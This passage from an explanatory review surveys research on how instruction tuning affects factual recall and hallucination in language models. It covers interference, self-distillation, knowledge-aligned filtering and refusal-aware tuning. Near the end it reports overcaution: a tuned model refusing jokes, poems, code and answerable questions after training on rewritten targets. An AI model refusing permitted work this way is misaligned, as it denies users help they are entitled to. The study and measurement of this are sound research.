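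The model learned every invented fact, whichever kind of name it had. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points, even at a million. Two intermediate kinds of name, in which identifier tokens replaced one or two of the ordinary ones, gave intermediate results. These are the figures for 10,000 facts of each kind:

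| Invented names | Similarity to real cities in the base model | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The results favour interference over two other explanations. If capacity were the problem, a million identifiers should have displaced about as much existing knowledge as a million names. If the model had only copied the behaviour of answering, the identifiers should also have done as much harm as the names, because both kinds of example require an answer the model could not have known.

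The results do not rule out a learned habit entirely. A model can easily distinguish "Loc_fcfb46ee" from the name of a city, so it could learn to answer without grounds only when a question contains something that looks like an identifier. If that habit spread most to the most similar questions, it would produce much the same pattern as the table. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the results are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural explanation.

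Changes inside the model are further evidence of interference. The researchers measured how far the internal representations of real places moved during training, using one minus the cosine similarity to their starting position. The change reached about 5% in the first pass with both kinds of name, then stayed there with the identifiers but rose to about 11% with the name-like places.

To explain why similarity would matter, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as a simple associative memory. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, and each possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. A matrix $W$ links them, so that the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Training on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ then changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by approximately

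$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j,\; k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to how similarly the model represents the two names. Each such change is small, but after many of them another country's score can exceed Italy's.

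In this account, forgetting increases with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. The account ranks the four kinds of name correctly when the number of facts is the same, but it does less well when the number differs and the similarities from the table are used as the overlaps. The product is then at least 200,000 for a million identifiers and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places, yet the name-like places caused more forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative, and the raw similarities may include a component that all place names share and that causes no interference.

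### Limiting the damage without changing the answers

If interference causes the forgetting, developers might prevent it by changing how the model learns instead of what it learns from. Kaplan and colleagues tried this in two ways. One was to train only some of the weights. Language models of this type alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which earlier research has linked to the storage of facts. Freezing one type of layer and training the other gave these accuracies:

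| Weights trained | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Known facts not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, without unknown facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When only its attention layers were trained, the model learned to answer questions but learned almost none of the new facts. Like stopping early, this avoids the damage by keeping the model from learning new knowledge. It suits a developer who only wants to teach the model a format or a task.

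Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts as well. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on known facts and kept a frozen copy. They then trained on all the facts with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{copy}}$$

where $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the ordinary instruction-tuning loss and $L_{\text{copy}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from those of the frozen copy. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. Accuracy on the known facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary tuning, and the model learned the unknown facts almost as well.

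Penalizing changes to the weights themselves was less effective. This and other methods that restrict the weights left accuracy on known facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. The result also fits the interference explanation, since a small change in the weights can still make Greece rank above Italy.

### How large the effect is on real instruction data

Facts the model has never seen make up less than half of a real instruction set, so Kaplan and colleagues tuned the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set with answers written by a language model. Another model picked out the examples that contained facts and wrote test questions about such facts. The researchers used only the questions that Qwen already answered reliably.

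| Version | Preferred in AlpacaEval | Final accuracy on known facts | Change from before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues put the loss from ordinary tuning at 7.4 points, but they measure it from the highest accuracy that any version reached during training. The ordinarily tuned model ended 2.6 points below its own starting point. A developer might lose less than that, because the accuracy figures come from the end of training, and the researchers would have stopped at the fourth pass. Their scores on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares answers to general instructions, come from that fourth pass.

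Khalil and Mourad (2026) report a much larger difference between released models in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, which describes their entry to a competition. Language models had to list facts from memory, such as the area of a lake, the neighbours of a country or the city where someone died, and the right response was sometimes an empty list. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 out of 1 as a base model and 0.568 in its instruction-tuned version.

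Those two scores come from different systems. The base model completed sentences such as "The total area of Vygozero is", while the tuned model answered questions through its chat interface. When Khalil and Mourad ran both versions of a model through the same sentence-completion system, the differences were smaller. They also asked for the areas of 100 places and checked whether the correct figure appeared at least once among several sampled answers:

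| Model family | Advantage of the base model, same system | Correct area among samples, base | Correct area among samples, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.085 | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.085 | 84% | 47% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.016 | 90% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.000 | 82% | 77% |

Tuning thus reduced recall considerably in the two Gemma 3 models but not in Gemma 2, so instruction tuning does not always reduce recall. This is consistent with the *Hallucinations Leaderboard*, where tuning raised factuality scores for some models and lowered them for others.

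Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 models forgot facts. But the models may still store the facts and give less varied answers, so that a correct figure appears less often when it isn't the most likely answer. This would disadvantage them in the competition system, which collects 64 to 256 answers to each question and keeps the ones that recur.

The competition scores have other limitations. The entrants were trying to win, and they built the final system around the base model. In the test on areas, they also chose the best wording for each model using the same 100 questions they scored. The scores combine recall with the ability to return an empty list, so they are not hallucination rates. Because Google and Mistral released only finished models, the comparison cannot separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of any later training.

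### How the type of instruction data matters

The risk also depends on the kind of answers in the instruction set. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, tuned LLaMA 7B on 40,000 examples from each of three sources. They then used GPT-4 to split the models' answers into factual statements and judge which were false. Averaged over five subject areas, the share of false statements per answer was 28.7% after tuning on conventional language tasks, 27.7% after tuning on instructions generated by a model, and 22.9% after tuning on real conversations between users and ChatGPT.

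Li and colleagues also combined the generated instructions with others to make a set of 100,000, then removed those that LLaMA 7B predicted very well or very poorly, leaving 40,000. The share of answers with at least one false statement fell from 57.7% with the full set to 49.5% with the smaller one. This may be because the poorly predicted examples were more likely to contain facts the model had not learned, but how predictable a text is also depends on its style and subject. The results also do not show that any of these sets increased hallucination, because the study did not compare them with the untuned model.

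*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) traced individual errors to the training data. The researchers tuned Llama 2 models either by changing all the weights or with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the answers, then read the training examples that contained the same phrases. They judged that 87% of the phrases from fully tuned models came from an example about a similar concept, compared with 13.9% for LoRA.

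In one case, a user asked about the longest and shortest words in English, and the answer contained material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Such errors look like interference between similar examples. The percentages depend on which concepts the experts considered similar, though, and an automatic measure of similarity between the phrases' contexts gave only a modest score.

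LoRA's advantage seems to conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that it did little to prevent forgetting. LoRA may protect stored knowledge mainly when the model learns few new facts through it, which could explain the difference. Ghosh and colleagues trained for three passes and found that LoRA mostly changed how answers began, while Kaplan and colleagues trained until their models had learned thousands of new facts.

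### Errors despite knowledge, and lost calibration

A model that gives a wrong answer after tuning may still know the fact. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, collected trivia questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts and asked them again with a different prompt. Three base models then got 3.7% to 13.9% of them wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

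The researchers also compared how confident base and instruction-tuned models were when they made such errors, measured by the probability of the answer's first token. About a fifth of the base Mistral 7B model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. The tuned model was thus less well calibrated, meaning its probabilities were a poorer guide to whether it was right.

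Schulman's argument may explain this. In the theatre example, a model trained on the data many times ends up giving 1921 a probability close to 1, although it had no grounds for the date at first. If training has the same effect on other questions, the model will give its guesses high probabilities there too. But Simhi and colleagues compared finished models, so later stages of training could also have caused the change.

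When tuning makes a model less calibrated, a developer who filters out low-probability answers will miss more hallucinations. Choosing a separate cut-off for each model partly fixes this. With these cut-offs, the share of Mistral's errors that counted as certain after tuning rose from 17.6% to 22.4% on one set of questions and fell from 39.6% to 28.7% on another.

### Whether accurate answers would prevent the harm

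Gekhman and colleagues took the answers for their unknown facts from Wikidata, so the facts were correct, but training on them still made the model less accurate. Both explanations predict this, because the model may be unable to recall a true fact, and learning that fact can interfere with its memory of a similar one. Training on accurate answers avoids teaching the model falsehoods but doesn't protect the facts it already knows.

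Training on more accurate answers can make a model less factual if the extra accuracy comes from outside the model. In the *FLAME* study, cited by Gekhman and colleagues, a model was less factual after training on answers from a version with access to retrieved documents than after training on answers from the pre-trained model alone. The retrieved documents probably introduced facts that the model did not know.

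Training on long answers carries a similar risk. Ghosh and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 detailed answers drawn largely from expert forums. The model learned to write equally long answers, which often began correctly but were then filled out with invented details. A model trained on answers that GPT-4 had shortened wrote in less depth but scored higher for factuality and helpfulness. Interference between facts would not explain this improvement. The first model had copied the style of its training answers, much as Schulman described.

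The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the main problem is a habit of answering without knowledge, the training answers have to match what the model knows. If it is interference, a developer can keep the answers and use self-distillation to protect the older facts. The experiment with "I don't know" doesn't show which explanation is right, because the new targets remove both the reward for ungrounded answers and the new facts. Self-distillation has so far been shown to work only on facts the model knew before tuning, and it may do nothing to stop a model from guessing about facts it didn't know.

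## Limiting training answers to what the model already knows

If facts that a model can't recall make bad training targets, a developer can remove them before training. Knowledge-aligned tuning is instruction tuning on answers that contain only claims the base model can already recall. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. A user asks what dark matter is, and the target answer calls it a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field and accounts for about 85% of the matter in the universe. The researchers asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions about the percentage, twice each. It answered 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Although the 85% figure was correct, they deleted it from the target because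 the model couldn't recall it, and kept the rest.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Split each target answer into single claims.
2. Set aside the claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and anything the prompt already states.
3. Estimate, for each remaining claim, whether the base model knows it.
4. Delete the unknown claims and have a language model rewrite the rest as a fluent answer, or write a refusal if too little is left.

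Some methods skip a step or treat the whole answer as one unit. They differ most in the third step, because nobody can read a model's knowledge directly.

### More accurate answers, a less accurate model

The strongest reason to limit training answers this way comes from FLAME's pilot experiment. Lin and colleagues had the base model Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. They then tuned one copy of the model on each set and tested both copies, without retrieval, on 183 other people.

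| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieval | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Tuned on biographies with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |

Retrieval raised the training biographies' score by 16 points, but the model tuned on them scored 2.2 points lower than the model tuned on biographies written without retrieval. The lower-scoring model made about two more unsupported claims per biography and hardly any more supported ones.

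If consistent target answers were enough to make a model consistent, improving the targets this much should have clearly improved the model. The gap of 2.2 points on 183 biographies could be partly chance, but even a tie would count against the hypothesis. Tuning on the model's own biographies didn't make it more factual either, though it lowered its factuality less.

### Answers written by the model itself

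FLAME's supervised stage extends this to general instructions. Lin and colleagues started from 3,200 Open Assistant instructions with human answers and had a tuned model pick out those that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee. They kept the human answers for the rest, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For each factual instruction, they showed the base model, Llama 2 70B, five similar instructions with human answers and sampled ten answers from it as the new training targets.

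On biographies, the model tuned on human answers alone had a FActScore of 44.7%, compared with 49.5% for the FLAME version. Unsupported claims fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while supported claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. The untuned model, with example biographies in its prompt, scored 53.1%, so FLAME recovered a little over half of what was lost by tuning on human answers alone. FLAME also raised the score from 38.6% to 41.4% on 241 factual instructions from AlpacaEval, but not on a third set of 141 instructions.

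A judge model preferred FLAME's answers to general instructions 51.2% of the time, so its instruction following didn't get worse. When the researchers also trained on the model's own answers to creative requests, that fell to 48.1%.

FLAME does not check individual claims. It treats everything the base model writes as part of the model's knowledge, even though base models hallucinate too. It also discards any claim in the human answer that is within the model's knowledge but missing from the model's own answer.

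### Estimating knowledge from token probabilities

In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) keep the human answers and look for claims that the base model gives a low probability. A raw probability could be low even when the model knows the fact, if the model would word it differently. Their method, UNIT, therefore uses claim-conditioned probability (CCP).

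For each token $t$ of a claim, the researchers take the model's most probable alternatives. A second model sorts these into a set $E$ that keeps the meaning, a set $C$ that contradicts it, and the rest, which it ignores. The uncertainty $u$ of claim $c$ follows from the probabilities $p$ of the alternatives:

$$\text{CCP}(t) = \frac{\sum_{E} p}{\sum_{E} p + \sum_{C} p}, \qquad u(c) = 1 - \prod_{t \in c} \text{CCP}(t)$$

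Suppose a model claims that a mountaineer was born in 1931. After "born in", the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.4, 1929 a probability of 0.3, 1934 a probability of 0.1 and "Wales" a probability of 0.2. Being born in Wales doesn't contradict being born in 1931, so the calculation excludes "Wales", and the CCP is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If the other tokens have a CCP of 1, the uncertainty of the claim is 0.5.

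The first variant, UNIT-cut, deletes the quarter of all claims in the data set with the highest uncertainty. Because this cut-off is relative, it would delete a quarter of the claims even if all of them were within the model's knowledge, and it would leave many unknown claims if only half were. The researchers say developers can choose a different cut-off.

They tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on LFRQA, a set of long human answers from seven fields including finance and biomedicine. They varied the amount of this data and sometimes added LIMA, the set of detailed answers that Ghosh and colleagues also used. UNIT-cut raised the share of true claims in all 32 comparisons with ordinary tuning. After training on all of LFRQA, the share of true claims in biographies rose from 50.2% to 70.5% with Llama and from 49.6% to 54.4% with Qwen. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts did little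 harm early in training. Here the models went through the data only three times, yet UNIT-cut still helped, so stopping early may not be enough on long answers.

Some of Llama's gain may come from giving less information. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model tuned on LIMA and judged which were more informative, ignoring whether they were true. Llama's informativeness score fell in all 16 comparisons, while Qwen's fell in only five. On biographies, for instance, Llama's score fell from 15.6% to 10.0% after training on all of LFRQA.

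CCP also depends on the text before a claim. Wu and colleagues give the example of $a = 2 + 2$ and $b = a + 1$. If an answer wrongly states that $a$ is 3 and then that $b$ is 4, the second step can get a low uncertainty because it follows from the first. They therefore apply the method only to instructions that ask for information.

The second variant, UNIT-ref, keeps every claim in the target answer and adds a "reflection" that lists up to ten uncertain ones. If there are none, the reflection is a statement of confidence, and if there are more than ten, it is a warning that most of the answer is uncertain. UNIT-ref had no statistically significant effect on the truthfulness of the answers themselves, so it only warns readers about possible hallucinations.

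The models' warnings are a poor guide to which claims are true. Measured against CCP, the models sorted their claims into certain and uncertain with a balanced accuracy of 57% to 72%, where guessing gives 50%. Measured against the facts, their balanced accuracy was 50.5% to 55.4%. CCP itself rarely exceeded 65% against the facts, even when it was calculated directly for every claim and the best cut-off was chosen in hindsight. Matching the facts is a harder test than estimating what a model knows, because a model can be certain of a falsehood.

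PRISM is a variant of knowledge-aligned tuning that works on single tokens instead of claims.

### Selecting whole examples

A developer can also drop entire examples. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, present a filter called NOVA. The base model answers each instruction several times, and the filter combines two measurements of these answers. One is their spread, calculated from the model's internal representations, which is small if the model gives much the same answer each time. The other shows how many of the answers agree with the target. A separate model groups answers that imply each other and finds the group in which the target fits best. For an instruction $q$ with target answer $r$,

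$$\text{familiarity}(q, r) = \frac{\text{share of the model's answers in the group that matches } r}{\text{spread of the model's answers to } q}$$

NOVA ranks all examples by familiarity and by the score of a quality model, averages the two ranks and keeps the top few per cent. The researchers tested it on Llama 3 8B with the 52,002 instructions of Alpaca and answers from GPT-4. These are the results of keeping 5%:

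| Training examples | FActScore on biographies | MT-Bench (instruction following) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| 5% chosen by quality only | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| 5% chosen by familiarity only | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| 5% chosen by both (NOVA) | 50.5% | 64.6 |

Selecting familiar training data clearly drives the factual gain. In the full comparison between NOVA and ordinary tuning, both models answered every prompt, so none of the gain came from refusals. But filtering for familiarity alone produced a model that followed instructions much less well. A base model can answer simple requests consistently, so such a filter probably favors them and gives the tuned model little practice with difficult ones.

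Using less data may also account for some of NOVA's advantage. Three filters that don't measure what the model already knows scored 46.7% to 47.2% with 5% of the examples. Their gains over training on all the examples were more than half as large as NOVA's. With 15% of the examples, NOVA's score fell to 46.9%.

*Mitigating Hallucinations of Large Language Models via Knowledge Consistent Alignment* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces KCA, a method that tests whether the base model already has the knowledge a training example requires. GPT-3.5 decides whether an instruction requires outside knowledge and, if so, writes a short reference text on the subject and turns it into three multiple-choice questions with four options each. The base model must answer all three correctly, which it would have a 1 in 64 chance of doing by guessing. If it fails, the developer can add the reference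 text to the prompt ("open-book" tuning), discard the example, or replace the target answer with a refusal.

The training set consisted of complex instructions derived from Alpaca, and GPT-4 judged whether each of the tuned model's answers contained any factual errors. With Llama 2 7B, the hallucination rate on one set of general instructions was 49.5% after ordinary tuning and between 45.5% and 47.0% with the three treatments. On a sample of TruthfulQA questions, the rate fell from 63.8% to 59.0% with open-book tuning, 54.3% with discarding and 49.2% with refusals. But with an older base model, Pythia 7B, open-book tuning raised the rate on another set of instructions from 58.0% to 65.5%.

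The exam is an imperfect measure of what a model knows. A model may recognise the right date among four options but be unable to produce it without seeing the options. The questions also come from text GPT-3.5 wrote about the subject, so they may not cover the particular claims in the target answer.

### Questioning the model about each claim

Recall Rewrite, the main method of Becker and colleagues, tests recall instead of recognition. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini splits the target answer into claims and writes five differently worded questions about each one. The base model answers every question twice, without seeing the target answer. GPT-5-mini then judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

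A claim counts as known if at least two of the model's answers to the five questions support it and no more than two contradict it. The researchers require two supporting answers because a single question can reveal the answer. They allow some contradictions because a vague question can have several correct answers.

They applied this to 3,468 first turns from Open Assistant. The answers contained about 64,000 claims, 38% of which needed no stored knowledge. Of the rest, Qwen 3 4B knew 79.4%. The rewriting left the typical answer at 97% of its original length and turned 302 answers into refusals.

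In one example, a user quotes a verse and asks which song it comes from. The human answer correctly names "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the base model named "Beautiful Day" by U2 in all ten attempts. Removing the title leaves no answer to the question, so the new target is a statement that the model lacks the information to answer.

The questioning sometimes goes wrong. For example, one target answer says that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The new information was the year, which the base model gave correctly in nine of ten answers. But the questions also asked for the city, and three answers with the wrong city were enough to get the claim deleted. No answer contradicted about 19% of the deleted claims, so the model may have known some of them.

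### A comparison under equal conditions

Becker and colleagues also applied FLAME and UNIT-cut to the same 3,468 examples and trained every version of Qwen 3 4B with the same settings. They added their own method, Evidence Rewrite. Like FLAME, it uses answers written by the base model, but it deletes the claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. The test consists of biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects from the WildHalu collection, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The number of unsupported claims in the table is calculated from the other figures.

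| Training answers | Refusals (of 500 biographies) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported-claim share | Share on WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

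Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims on both tests, but with it the model declined half of the biographies. It made half as many supported claims as the standard version and less than a quarter as many unsupported ones. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost no supported ones. A user who wants as few false statements as possible would choose Recall Rewrite, but one who also wants information might well prefer UNIT-cut.

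The same experiment had a smaller effect on a second base model, OLMo 3 7B. Recall Rewrite raised the share on biographies from 37.3% to 47.3%, and refusals rose from 3 to 120.

### What the refusals do to the score

Becker and colleagues also report a FActScore that counts each refusal as 100% supported. On biographies, it is 34.1% for standard tuning and 76.4% for Recall Rewrite, which looks like a far larger improvement than the one in the table. The 248 biographies that the Recall Rewrite model did write average only 52.4%, and the refusals supply the rest:

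$$\frac{252 \times 100 + 248 \times 52.4}{500} = 76.4$$

The average of 52.4% is a little below the supported-claim share of 56.2% because it gives every biography the same weight, while the share pools all claims. Under the other two counting rules, the lead shrinks or reverses:

| Treatment of a refusal | Standard tuning | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as 100% supported | 34.1% | 76.4% |
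| Left out | 33.6% | 52.4% |
| Counts as 0% supported | 33.3% | 26.0% |

Even with refusals left out, the standard model's average includes people whom the Recall Rewrite model declined to write about. Becker and colleagues also compare the models on the 248 people about whom both wrote. The standard model made 14.7 supported and 15.6 unsupported claims per biography, so 48.5% of its claims were supported. The Recall Rewrite model made 10.3 and 8.0, or 56.3% supported. The gain on the same people is therefore about 8 points rather than 20. The Recall Rewrite model's answers were also 40% shorter, and shorter answers tend to have a higher share of supported claims anyway.

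The model was usually right to refuse, though. Of its 252 refusals, 224 were about people for whom fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were true. One was Maja Jager, a Danish archer. The standard model described her as a Swedish singer, making 21 false claims and one true one. Only one refusal was about someone the standard model got mostly right, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

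Refusals on WildHalu were less accurate. Eight of the 55 were for subjects that the standard model described mostly correctly. For example, all 21 of its claims about Lovenox, a drug for blood clots, were true.

The model's refusal rate depends heavily on the number of refusals in the training data. When the researchers kept only 100 of the 302 refusals, the model declined 66 biographies, and 43.9% of its claims were supported. That share is slightly below UNIT-cut's 45.1%, and the model also made far fewer supported claims than UNIT-cut. A stricter test of what counts as known raised the share to 49.8%. Much of Recall Rewrite's lead therefore comes from teaching the model to refuse, though deleting unknown claims from the other answers may also contribute.

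### Changing only the share of known claims

The methods in this comparison differ in answer length, number of refusals and who wrote the text, so Becker and colleagues ran a test in which they changed only which claims they kept. All three training sets had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals each. Among claims that need stored knowledge, the first set kept only those the model knew, the second kept equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and the third kept only unknown claims.

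| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals (of 500 biographies) | Supported claims | Supported-claim share | Share on WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

The model trained only on known claims had a clearly higher share, which supports the idea behind all these methods. But the other two models hardly differed. If every unknown claim did equal harm, the model trained on half of them should have had a share about midway between the other two.

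The refusals suggest an explanation. All three sets contain the same 302 refusals, but only the first produced a model that often declines to answer. In that set, the examples give answers where the model has the knowledge and tend to be refusals where it doesn't, so it can learn to refuse when it lacks the knowledge. The other sets also train it to give answers it doesn't know, so the refusals no longer follow a pattern. If this is right, a moderate number of unknown claims is enough to keep the model from learning when to refuse, and adding more makes little difference.

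The results for the original data also don't fit a simple relation between unknown claims and errors. About 79% of the claims that needed knowledge in the original answers were known, yet standard tuning on them gave a share of only 36.0%, lower than tuning on the set with no known claims. The original answers were longer (18.5 claims on average, against 12.6) and had no added refusals, and the model trained on them wrote longer biographies. Length can therefore affect the measured share about as much as a large change in the proportion of known claims.

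Answer length doesn't explain the advantage of the fully known set, since its training answers were the longest of the three sets, at 16.5 claims. Selection may explain part of it, because the model declined to answer about 214 people and probably kept the easier ones. The test covered only one base model and one data set.

### Why FLAME's gain did not appear again

Lin and colleagues found that the model's own answers made better training targets than human ones, while Becker and colleagues found that they made slightly worse ones. Both studies used Open Assistant instructions, and the most obvious difference between them is the base model. Lin and colleagues used Llama 2 70B, which has about 17 times as many parameters as the Qwen 3 4B model that Becker and colleagues used. A smaller model puts more false claims into the training answers it writes, and tuning on those answers trains it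 to make such claims.

The result for Evidence Rewrite supports this explanation. The method also starts from the model's own answers but removes the unsupported claims. After training, 42.3% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 34.0% for FLAME. The comparison isn't exact, because Evidence Rewrite also has the base model expand its first answer before the check. Without that step, the share was 37.8%, which is still higher than FLAME's, but there were only 2,453 supported claims, so part of the difference may come from shorter answers.

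The replication also differed in its method. Lin and colleagues sampled ten answers for each factual instruction, which might average out some fabrications, since the model is less likely to repeat an invented date than one it learned in training. They picked out the factual instructions with their own tuned model, whereas the replication used GPT-4o-mini. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the safest conclusion is that a model's own text is a poor guide to what it knows unless the model is already fairly accurate.

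### The price of the filtering

The GPT-5-mini calls in Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 for 3,468 examples, or about 1.3 cents per example. At that rate, a million similar examples would cost about $12,700. The base model also has to generate about 400,000 answers for this small set, and Becker and colleagues consider the method too expensive for large instruction sets in its present form. A developer who changes the base model can reuse the claims and questions but must repeat the answering, judging and rewriting. UNIT bases its estimate on the model's probabilities for existing text, so it needs no generated answers for that step, but it still has to split and rewrite the training answers.

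The rewriting can also train a model to refuse questions it can answer. GPT-5-mini replaced seven answers with refusals even though none of their claims were unknown, including the answer to a small logic puzzle about pizza. It replaced code with refusals especially often. In one case, it discarded a working Python program because of a single doubtful claim about how to number the elements of a sequence.

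The tuned model learned this behavior. On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows formal instructions, it declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. These refusals account for the whole drop in its score, from 57.5% to 54.3%. Its average over four general tests, including coding and mathematics, fell by only 0.9 points.

The model declined 66.3% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 43.9% for the standard version. But 28.6% of its refusals on that test were of questions with a real answer, up from 21.0%. The researchers suggest correcting some of these errors by forbidding the rewriter from refusing when it has removed no claims.

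## Training a model to say it does not know

When Recall Rewrite removed unknown claims from the training answers, the tuned model also learned to decline many questions. Refusal-aware tuning is a form of instruction tuning that mainly aims to teach a model to decline questions it can't answer. The target answers to these questions include an expression of uncertainty, such as "I don't know". The developer must identify these questions, and the tuned model must recognise similar ones later. If it can't, it declines questions it would have answered correctly, which researchers call over-refusal.

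### Marking the questions a model gets wrong

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, describe a widely used version with four steps:

1. Ask the base model every question in the training set once.
2. Mark a question as certain if the model's answer matches the correct one, and as uncertain if it doesn't.
3. Write a target that gives the correct answer, asks whether the model is sure of it, and ends with "I am sure" or "I am unsure".
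4. Fine-tune with the usual loss on the answer and the statement of certainty.

The training target contains the correct answer even if the model doesn't know it. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on such targets for many passes does harm, but Zhang and colleagues made only one pass over the data. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant, R-Tuning-R, which replaces the answers the model doesn't know with phrases like "It is impossible to know". When asked what field the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in, an ordinarily tuned model answered "Music", while the R-Tuning-R model said that it did not know.

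The researchers tuned three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on MMLU and on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions. They scored the main version by average precision, which is high when the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The largest model scored 77.3 on kinds of ParaRel question absent from training, compared with 64.1 after ordinary tuning. The difference was only 0.4 points on the kinds it had trained on. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse on the unfamiliar kinds than it did after ordinary tuning.

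Another variant labels questions without needing the correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half with the most varied answers are labeled unsure. This variant had higher average precision than the main version in 8 of 12 comparisons. But it labels a question as certain when the model repeats the same wrong answer every time, and it labels half of the questions as unsure however much the model knows.

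### Fewer errors through fewer answers

With R-Tuning-R, the 13-billion-parameter model was right on 87.1% of the familiar ParaRel questions it answered. The ordinarily tuned model, which answered everything, was right on 66.5%. That looks like a large gain, but the R-Tuning-R model answered only 44% of the questions. Multiplying its accuracy by its answer rate gives shares of all questions:

| Test questions | Tuning | Right | Wrong | Declined |
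|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar kinds | Ordinary | 66.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
| | R-Tuning-R | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| ParaRel, other kinds | Ordinary | 41.8% | 58.2% | 0% |
| | R-Tuning-R | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | Ordinary | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| | R-Tuning-R | 24.4% | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| MMLU, other subjects | Ordinary | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0% |
| | R-Tuning-R | 32.5% | 15.8% | 51.7% |

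The model's shares of right and wrong answers both fell, so it made fewer errors because it answered less. If it had known more, its share of right answers would have risen. On the familiar ParaRel questions, the share of right answers fell by 28.2 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 27.8. The trade-off was better in the other three tests, where the model avoided 1.8 to 2.7 wrong answers for each right answer it lost.

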